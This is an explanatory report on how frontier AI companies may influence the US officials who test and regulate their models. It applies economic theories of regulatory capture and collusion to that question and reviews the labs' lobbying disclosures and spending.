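# Influence of frontier AI companies over the officials meant to oversee them

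## Who oversees frontier AI companies, and what counts as undue influence

Frontier AI companies, or labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several government offices test their models, advise the President about them or write the rules they work under. The labs try to influence those offices. They lobby and send officials draft policy, their executives and investors fund election campaigns, and their staff take government jobs and later return. Most of this is legal, and officials find some of it useful, but it is hard to tell when it has led the government to adopt a company's preferences as public policy.

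Economists describe oversight with three roles. When a couple pay a builder to rewire their house, the couple are the principal, who sets the goal, and the builder is the agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The couple can't see behind the plaster, so they send in an inspector, the overseer, to check the wiring and report to them. But if the builder chooses which rooms the inspector sees, or the inspector hopes to work for the builder later, the couple may get a clean report on bad wiring. They would then be worse off than with no inspector, because they would wrongly believe the wiring was safe.

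In AI policy, the principal is the public, acting through elected government, and the agent is the lab. This description fits only loosely at present, because labs build models for their owners and customers, and the public can hold them only to the law and to whatever they agree to. It would fit much better in a national AI project, meaning an effort to develop advanced AI that is directed or sponsored by a government and carried out largely by private labs. The government would set the goals, the labs would do the work and officials would check it. If the labs had already shaped those officials' judgement, the project might pursue the labs' goals rather than the public's.

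### The chain from voters to labs

Authority over the labs starts with voters, who elect Congress and the President. Congress can pass statutes, set budgets and question officials. The President appoints the senior officials who deal with the labs and directs them by executive order. Congress has left most of the work on frontier models to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 briefing for legislators, still treated a federal testing requirement as something Congress might consider.

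What exists instead is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for pre-release review, meaning government testing of a new model before the company releases it. A lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Taking part is voluntary, and the order creates no power to license models. The work falls to a crowd of offices:

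| Overseer | Where it sits | Its part in overseeing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements with labs |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Its director decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Advises on that decision and on the review framework |
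| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Its director, the President's science adviser, does the same |
| Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Treasury and Homeland Security departments | Design the review framework with the Defense Department |

In October 2026 Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name matches an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, 2026, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence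 (CAISSI).

CAISI's work is the closest to an inspector's. According to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Biden administration modeled its testing process on those of British and European bodies that took a more active approach. CAISI's counterparts are the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

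CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, is small and its leadership is unstable. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their job includes keeping American AI ahead. A White House official attributed the move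 to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press story, some critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money.

The federal highway safety agency is better equipped than the officials who oversee AI. It crash-tests cars itself, publishes the measurements and uses them to set national standards. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI companies and auditors they have picked do almost all the testing of frontier models. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that his group had investigated one hacking incident at OpenAI's invitation, and nondisclosure agreements limit what such researchers may discuss. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat,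 and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to turn CAISI and the national laboratories into federal testing sites and to admit many more independent testers. Their letter is not binding, but it shows Congress trying to use its role in oversight.

### What regulatory capture means

The usual name for undue influence over an overseer is regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as policy that moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, because the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about. Ordinary influence covers far more. A lab that wins one argument on its merits has influenced policy without capturing it, and so has a lab that talks officials out of a mistake. On Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone who alleges capture should show:

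- a public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could prove the statement wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, aimed at the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is hard to define for AI. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for medicines, but there is little statute on frontier models, and people disagree in good faith about whether speed or compulsory tests would serve the public better. Trump rescinded his predecessor's main AI safety order on the day he took office, having just won an election. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count as capture than the same deregulation by an agency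 acting on its own. Anyone who calls the rescission capture therefore has to explain why it was capture despite the election.

Most accusations of capture lack evidence that the industry acted to bring it about. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, because it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it.

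A rule that suits the industry can also wrongly suggest capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. The decision kept competitors off the air and became a textbook example of capture, but listeners and manufacturers had wanted it too. Moss and Carpenter, in the same book's *Conclusion*, report no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure.

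The same caution applies to the labs. Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026 and announced the Super Intelligence Force days later, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). This shows that the executives had access, but not what they asked for or what Trump would have done without them. The Force is also supposed to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is also unclear whether donations change politicians' views, since a company may give to a politician who already agrees with it. Similarly, a policy the labs like, such as the refusal to license models, may come from officials who already dislike licensing. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross warned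 against overregulation and urged closer work with industry to counter China, a view that an overseer can sincerely hold without any lab's influence.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. If the public interest lies in people knowing how dangerous these models are, which could be disputed on security grounds, the halt was a clear shift away from it. Capture would also require action by the industry, and this evidence shows none. Hsiao traces the instruction to the administration, and by August OpenAI was pressing policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. On that evidence the halt weakened oversight but was not capture, though new documents could change the verdict.

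Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict test will miss some real cases. They accept that risk because they think false accusations are much more common. The trade-off looks worse for AI than for most industries because so much of the record is closed. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not release the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whose full title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders cannot measure a shift in a text they cannot read, so a finding of "not proven" is weak reassurance.

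### Why officials need the companies

Officials could avoid some of this risk by keeping their distance from the labs, but they would know much less about what they oversee. The labs have the unreleased models and the training records, and they employ most of the people who understand them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in complicated fields policy can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they have to get specialised information from the firms. Such policy may still be better than a ban or no regulation at all.

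Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a different lesson from the same dependence. He expects large technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them, so he would rather leave new technology to general law, such as liability for harm, that courts apply to everyone. His argument is strongest against detailed rules written early. It is weaker against pre-release review, because courts usually address a harm only after it has happened. Regulators can also escape the dependence. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation brings in outweighs the problem.

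### Weak and strong capture

Capture is weak when the industry has distorted a policy but the public is still better off with it than without it. Capture is strong when the public would do better to scrap the policy or replace it completely. Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. An uncaptured policy is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η, which happens when C is greater than B − K − η.

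Suppose a review scheme has benefits of 10 and costs of 3, and any positive net benefit is enough (η = 0). Capture that destroys 4 of the benefits is weak, because the public still gains 3, while capture that destroys 8 is strong, because the public ends up worse off by 1. The classification also depends on the scheme's net benefit before capture. If the benefits had been only 4, the net benefit would have been 1, and even mild capture could have eliminated it.

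Capture of voluntary review could be strong even though the review itself costs little, because a nominal review of AI models could hold off a real one. Olney valued the railroad commission because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and so protected the railroads from harsher laws. The comparison with no regulation at all leaves out this kind of loss, and anyone who thinks a real review of AI models would otherwise arrive should count it as part of C.

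Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and credit defences such as court review, the press and the public's right to comment on draft rules. These defences are weaker for frontier AI, so their view of older agencies offers only modest reassurance. The public cannot comment on an unpublished framework, and the order behind it creates no rights that a private party could enforce in court.

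Capture can also make regulation either stricter or weaker. Earlier scholars worried about firms that sought regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think a different form, which they call corrosive capture, is more common today. In this form, firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. One way to do this is through preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Costly rules may hurt a lab's smaller rivals more than the lab itself, so a lab that asks for stricter rules faces the same test as one that fights them.

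A lab can reach an overseer by several channels. Economists' formal models of collusion, in which the agent and the overseer strike a bargain at the principal's expense, fit some of them better than others:

- Labs pay lobbyists to put their case to legislators and officials.
- Companies, executives and investors fund campaigns, often through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.
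- People pass through the revolving door between government posts and the companies or investors those posts affect.
- Labs write policy texts whose ideas or wording officials can take up.
- Officials learn much of what they know about new models from the firms that built them.
- Labs influence which problems and options officials consider at all, a channel known as agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 expert interviews by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

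## How an overseer comes to serve the company it watches

### Small groups with large stakes

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of why regulation favours industry in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that the state can coerce people in ways that even its strongest citizens cannot. An industry can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and it gives politicians votes and money in return. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate it with that idea.

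Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why an industry can prevail over a public that far outnumbers it. Members of a small group each have more at stake, so they have more reason to organise. Suppose a rule costs each of 330 million Americans one dollar and five labs share the proceeds equally. Each lab gains $66 million, enough to justify a large team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to Congress to save a dollar. Dickinson rests part of his case against new technology statutes on this reasoning, but it applies just as well to removing rules, since a few labs gain from dropping a safety test while everyone else shares the added risk.

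Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Farmers wanted to use heavier trucks, while railroads wanted less competition from trucks. The limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railroads mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

Later economists found the theory too sweeping. Consumer groups won several fights over regulation in the 1970s, and Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976 to say that officials weigh competing interests and that business sometimes loses. A critique in ProMarket faults Stigler for treating regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it, and for treating the state as a single actor. The second fault matters a great deal for AI because CAISI's testers, the White House and Congress may want different things, and a lab that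 has won over the testers still has to worry about what the others find out.

### A bargain between the overseer and the agent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) divides a hierarchy into a principal, an overseer, whom Tirole calls the supervisor, and an agent. His examples include a government, its defence department and a contractor, and the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a student. In most of them, the supervisor knows more than the principal about the agent's work and can cover for the agent.

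In one of Tirole's examples, a factory engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the two, getting the truth is easy. The owner pays the engineer a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and docks the worker's pay for faulty pieces. This fails once the worker can give the engineer something the owner can't see, which Tirole calls a hidden transfer, because the worker gains from a low count and can share the gain with the engineer. If the owner observes only that the goods have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

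In a less extreme case, the owner later learns something about quality, say from customers' complaints, and can tie the engineer's pay to it. For frontier AI, the equivalent of those complaints would be an accident after release that a test should have predicted, but the official who ran the test may have left by then.

Hidden transfers are seldom cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with the workers they supervised. Tirole thinks such coalitions are easier to maintain in long relationships, because people who work together for years can return favours. He suggests this is one reason governments have independent civil servants who move between posts.

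Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, turned the idea into a model of regulation, which a journal published in 1991. The principal is Congress, the overseer is an agency and the agent is a firm whose costs are either low or high. The firm knows its costs and Congress doesn't. Events then run as follows:

1. The agency investigates. It may find proof of the firm's true costs, or it may find nothing.
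2. Congress announces what it will pay the firm and the agency, depending on what the agency reports.
3. The firm and the agency can make a private deal.
4. The agency reports. It can show its proof or pretend it found nothing, but it can't forge proof.

If Congress has no proof of a firm's costs, it must offer enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference as profit. Proof of low costs would eliminate this profit, so the low-cost firm will pay to suppress that proof. A high-cost firm makes no such profit either way, so it has no reason to suppress evidence. The danger of capture therefore arises only when the agency holds evidence that would cost the firm money. For a frontier AI company, this could be a test result showing that its model can carry out serious cyberattacks, if the result would delay a release or lose the company a contract.

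### What an honest report costs

A firm can't pass value to an official without waste. A bribe may land both in court, an expensive dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the firm, and some favours offend an official's sense of duty. Laffont and Tirole represent this waste with one number, λ, so that giving the official a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ).

To derive the condition for honesty, let D be what concealment is worth to the company, and let k = 1/(1 + λ) be the fraction of each dollar the company spends that reaches the official as a benefit. Let R be how much better off the principal makes the official for reporting the evidence than for hiding it.

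- The company will spend at most D on concealment.
- The official can therefore receive at most kD from the company.
- The official has no reason to hide the evidence if R is at least kD.

Suppose, using invented figures, that hiding a bad test result is worth $200 million to a lab because it can then release its model on time. Suppose also that one cent of each dollar the lab spends reaches the official as a benefit, so k is 0.01. The official can then gain at most 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million, from staying silent. The public must make honesty worth at least that much to every official who could hide the result alone. Five such rewards would use up CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

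Governments don't pay testers bonuses like that, but the reward, R, also includes promotion, reputation, professional pride and the fear of being found out. Many officials would report a dangerous model for no reward at all. Still, the value of concealment, D, can grow as the labs grow while an official's pay and prospects stay the same. If concealment were worth $2 billion, the required reward would be $20 million.

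The value of k is much harder to guess. Laffont and Tirole list several ways to reward an official besides bribes: future jobs, personal relationships, holding back public criticism of the agency, and campaign money or votes for the politicians who influence the agency. They quote a warning from J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, that a procurement officer who was too hard on contractors might damage his chances of a second career. Jobs may cost the company unusually little, because it gets a useful employee for the salary. If so, k could be far above 0.01. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often treat job promises and bribes as substitutes, and model how they differ.

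In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress pays the agency enough to report honestly, so the firm never bribes it. The threat of collusion is still costly, because Congress has to reward the agency and rewrite the firm's contract to prevent it. So the absence of bribes is poor evidence that an industry has no power over its overseer.

The result holds only if the principal, the body the overseer reports to, wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, but acknowledge that this oversimplifies because interest groups also influence its members. The problem is worse in AI policy if an administration has staked its reputation on fast releases. If an official expects to lose their post for delivering bad news, their reward for reporting it (R) is negative, and a lab can get their silence without offering anything.

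The kind of evidence the official has also matters. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000) studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, and found that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra when the supervisor's report is hard information. This is more optimistic than Laffont and Tirole's result, which also assumes hard evidence but concerns a firm with private knowledge of its costs. Some AI evidence is hard, such as a recorded cyberattack that another team can repeat. A judgement that a lab's safeguards are "adequate" is much softer, and an official can slant it without hiding any document.

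An official may also agree not to monitor a company. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the extended model, the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Tests of frontier models can be slow and need the lab's cooperation, so the danger is harder to dismiss in AI oversight. If an inspector agrees not to run a test, there is also no suppressed result for anyone to discover later.

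### Three ways to keep the overseer honest

A principal who can't afford a large R can try to make a smaller one sufficient.

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to lower D, the value of concealment. Congress reimburses more of the firm's costs, so a low-cost firm gains less by hiding that its costs are low, but the firm also has less reason to cut them. An AI regulator could lower D by responding to a bad test result with a required repair to the specific problem instead of a ban on the model. If that halved D to $100 million, the necessary reward would fall to $1 million.

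Taken too far, this defeats the purpose, because a lab has no reason to hide a result that has no consequences. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has few formal consequences, although a leaked result could still hurt a lab's standing with customers or investors. D also depends on whether the government can do without the company. In Laffont and Tirole's model, if Congress is willing to shut down a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. A government that depends on a single lab can't credibly threaten to shut it down.

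Another way is to lower k, for instance by restricting the jobs an official may take later. If k fell from 0.01 to 0.005, R could again fall to $1 million. But Laffont and Tirole warn that such restrictions have serious drawbacks where expertise is scarce, and it is scarcer in frontier AI than in most other fields.

The principal can also add a second overseer with access to the same evidence, so that the lab must silence both. If each official would gain $1 million by reporting, the lab would have to spend $100 million on each, which uses up the whole $200 million that concealment is worth. A second overseer helps only if the two don't collude and neither depends on the other for information. Two agencies that both rely on a lab's own summary of its tests don't provide independent checks.

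The second overseer needn't be a government agency. In a companion paper also called *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole consider regulatory hearings, where advocacy groups can challenge a proposal from a regulator who may have sided with the industry. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that several private bodies, authorised by government, certify labs. Labs would volunteer in exchange for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition between these bodies might improve their methods, but two certifiers with access to the same lab would be closer to what the model requires. If each lab chooses its own certifier, the certifiers have a reason to please the labs, a danger that Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

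### Lobbying as help for allies

Most lobbying doesn't look like buying silence. Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which is strange if they aim to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) lists other facts that don't fit well with vote buying. The typical contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000. One careful study found that farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 to win votes during debate on the 1985 farm bill, so the votes cost them almost nothing. Public interest groups with no money to give also get plenty of meetings.

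Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying works because legislators lack time. A senator cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist specialises in one issue. The lobbyist helps a senator who already shares the client's aim by providing research, draft amendments, speeches and news of how colleagues will vote. The senator gets more done without changing their mind. There is no deal to enforce, and neither side has much reason to deceive the other.

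Suppose a senator's aide works 40 hours a week and spends 4 of them on AI policy. If a lobbyist saves the office 10 hours by writing a speech it would have written anyway, and the office keeps its old priorities, only 1 of those hours goes to AI. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is more like a matching grant, in which the lobbyist works an hour on AI for every hour the aide does. Each hour the aide spends on AI then gets more done, so the aide might spend 8 hours on it instead of 4. AI would get 16 hours of work in total, and the aide's time for everything else would fall from 36 hours to 32.

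On this theory, lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who can get the most done, such as committee chairs, and mostly leave opponents and undecided legislators alone. As an exception, Hall and Deardorff think it makes sense to try persuasion or exchange when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They also suspect that campaign contributions work mainly by showing that a group shares a legislator's aims, or by getting a phone call returned so the group can offer help.

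A study that measures only changed votes will therefore miss most of the effect. A senator who says that lobbyists "just provide information" may be sincere. But groups with money get more of their allies' time, so the public can be badly represented even if no representative does anything corrupt.

Hall and Miler (2008) extend the theory to oversight, arguing that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who contest an agency's decisions. Such interventions take a lot of work, so the agency reads them as a warning that it may face investigations or sanctions if it doesn't respond. A lab could therefore pressure CAISI through a friendly senator without contacting a tester.

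### Contributions as bids

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) gives money a more direct role. In their model of trade policy, each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. There is no haggling and no hidden evidence, but it is still an exchange, since the contribution depends on the policy. The government then chooses the policy that makes G as large as possible:

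G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions, W is the welfare of society as a whole, and a is the weight the government puts on welfare compared with contributions. The higher a is, the larger the contributions needed to influence the government.

Suppose that dropping a safety test would gain a lab $200 million but leave society as a whole, including the lab, $50 million worse off. If a is 3, meaning the government values a dollar of social welfare as much as three dollars of contributions, it will require at least $150 million to drop the test, and the lab will pay. If a is 5, it will require at least $250 million, which is more than the lab would gain, so the test stays. These sums are far larger than ordinary contributions, and the main evidence for or against the theory is whether policy responds to money at all.

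Serlin and You (2026) observe that most accounts of trade lobbying either use this bidding framework or don't specify how lobbying works, and that the framework conflicts with a large body of evidence on lobbying. The small contributions and the attention to allies that Hall and Deardorff describe are part of that evidence. The framework may fit better where the sums are much larger. A super PAC can spend millions on a single race, and a politician may change position to keep that money from going to an opponent.

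### Officials who come to share the industry's view

An official can also side with a company out of sincere belief. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, or people they know.

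Shared background, status and personal ties could easily influence officials who oversee AI companies. A government tester who trained in machine learning may feel more at home with a lab's researchers than with other civil servants. The lab's researchers may also be better known and better paid, and some may be old classmates. If one of them says a worrying test result is an artefact, the tester may believe it more readily than if a stranger had said so. The effect should be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, because the official then has to rely on someone's judgement.

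Relationships also matter in Tirole's model, but there they help the overseer and the agent keep a bargain, while in Kwak's account they change what the overseer believes. Rewarding honest reporting does nothing in Kwak's account, because the official already reports honestly. Bans on later jobs would also do little. Hiring testers from varied backgrounds and having outsiders argue against the lab's interpretation would help more.

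Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Officials may agree with a lab because the lab is right, and the training they share with its staff often makes them competent to judge. The best evidence would come from comparing officials who saw the same material but differed mainly in their ties to the industry. Cultural capture also fits badly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to have intended the shift. A lab that cultivates officials to bring about that shift might meet the definition, but a friendship from graduate school would not.

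### When labs want different things

So far this section has considered a single company. Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) models groups that compete with each other. A group's influence depends on how much pressure it applies relative to its opponents. A subsidy for one group means a tax on another, and a wasteful policy takes more from the losers than it gives the winners, so the losers have more reason to resist. But they need to be organised to do so, and when the labs all lobby for the same policy, the only people left to oppose them may be the unorganised public.

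Grossman and Helpman's model, in which several parties each make offers to one decision-maker, gives a similar result. Economists call this kind of model common agency. In the earlier example, a government wanted $150 million from a lab to drop a safety test. Now there is a second lab, and for simplicity the government's price stays the same.

| Value to Lab A of dropping the test | Value to Lab B | Combined value | Result at a price of $150 million |
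|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $400 million | Test dropped |
| $200 million | Nothing | $200 million | Test dropped |
| $200 million | Minus $150 million | $50 million | Test kept |

Lab B might want to keep the test because its own models pass easily and a rival's don't. If Lab A is willing to offer $50 million more than the least the government would accept to drop the test, Lab B must pay about $50 million to keep it. Policy then ends up where it would have been if neither lab had spent anything. Spending is therefore a poor measure of influence, because it can be high when labs cancel each other out and low when they all agree and nobody opposes them.

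The overseer also benefits when labs' interests conflict. If Lab B loses business because Lab A has hidden a bad result, Lab B has a reason to find and expose that result without being paid to. Laffont and Tirole describe a similar case in which one group of customers pays a firm to tell the truth because another group would pay it to lie.

This suggests that the labs have the most influence on issues where they agree and the least where they disagree. When they agree, each lab would like the others to pay for the lobbying. Because there are only a handful of labs, they can solve this problem through a trade association or a shared super PAC.

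Laffont and Tirole also show when the prediction could fail. In one version of their model, environmentalists want a polluting firm to produce less. When Congress is poorly informed about a high-cost firm, it orders less production, so the environmentalists gain from its ignorance. A low-cost firm also gains, because it can keep its extra profit. Although the two groups have opposite interests in most respects, their pressures on the agency add up. In general, a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the principal (here, Congress) uninformed, because the agency's power comes from its ability to hide information.

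Two labs might disagree about whether federal law should override state laws and still both want their test results kept secret. Their disagreement over federal law would not weaken their influence over secrecy. The prediction that divided companies have little influence should therefore be applied one issue at a time, and "agreement" should include agreement on what the government and the public are told.

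Even a clear pattern could have other explanations. Labs may agree on a policy because it is good, or because officials already favoured it and the labs saw an easy win. The best tests of the prediction are cases in which a lab changes sides or officials act against a position that all the labs share.

The theories differ in what they would lead an observer to find:

| Theory | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
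|---|---|---|
| Concentrated gains | Labs win on rules that matter greatly to them and cost each citizen little | An unorganised public often beats the labs on such rules |
| Hidden bargain | Officials omit or soften findings mainly when these would cost a lab a lot, and lenient officials get better jobs later | Officials report costly findings as readily as harmless ones |
| Help for allies | Lobbyists concentrate on powerful allies, who then work harder on AI but vote as before | Lobbyists spend most of their time on opponents and the undecided |
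| Bids for policy | Politicians change position when large sums are on offer | Money goes to politicians whose positions would have been the same without it |
| Cultural capture | Officials with close ties to labs judge the same evidence more favourably, even with nothing to gain | Ties make no difference once officials have seen the same evidence |
| Competition among labs | Labs get their way more often when united, and on secrecy even when they disagree about other things | Labs get their way just as often when divided |

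## Lobbying: what is spent, what is disclosed and what it buys

The labs report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every three months. These reports are the best public record of the labs' lobbying. Each one lists the amount spent, the topics covered and the government bodies the company's lobbyists contacted, but not what the company asked for or whether it got it.

### Who has to register

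The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who lobbies for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spends at least 20% of the time they work for that client on lobbying. A company that employs such a person must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

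A lobbying contact is a message to a "covered" official about a law, a rule, a contract or some other policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, White House staff, the heads of agencies and other political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered. A lab could therefore dispute a test result with a career tester at CAISI every week without having to disclose it. Yet in Laffont and Tirole's model, testers are the officials whose silence would benefit a lab most.

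Companies can satisfy the lobbying disclosure form with different amounts of detail. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven in-house lobbyists and more than a dozen bills, and shows that the lobbyists approached both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 reports spending of $890,000 and names four lobbyists. It names no bill and describes most of their work in a single line as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

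### What the reports leave out

The lobbying disclosure form has no line for the position a company took, the names of the officials it lobbied, the dates of meetings or the amount spent on each topic. For example, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in 2026. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia has argued against them, but the filings don't show this disagreement.

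Advice on strategy often goes undisclosed too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* cites TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works on its messaging with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. The 2024 newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands* reported that OpenAI's global affairs department had grown to 35 people. Some may have worked abroad or had nothing to do with lobbying, but the four people named in OpenAI's report are clearly a small part of its policy staff.

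Lobbying reports rarely name chief executives either. A chief executive who phones the President a few times a year is far below the 20% threshold, so the reports don't name the company leaders who called Trump in May 2026, shortly before he signed the order on pre-release review. The Act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and anything a person contributes as a member of a federal advisory committee. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, so what they tell the administration there does not legally count as lobbying.

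### How much the labs spend

OpenAI and Anthropic started late and have grown quickly:

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $210,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| January–March 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 | $920,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $920,000 | $1.01 million |
| October–December 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
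| April–June 2026 | $1.20 million | $1.97 million |

These figures come from the companies' own filings, except Anthropic's for 2023. Legilist, a site that compiles lobbying records, has Anthropic's figures from 2024 to early 2026, and Ithildin, an anonymous research site, has OpenAI's up to 2025. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives both companies' figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One gives those for the second. Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) and must consist of fees to outside firms, because Anthropic didn't register its own lobbyists until March 2024.

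In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million.

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure also includes what outside lobbying firms reported earning from the three companies. A company's own total should already include those fees, so adding them counts the same money twice.

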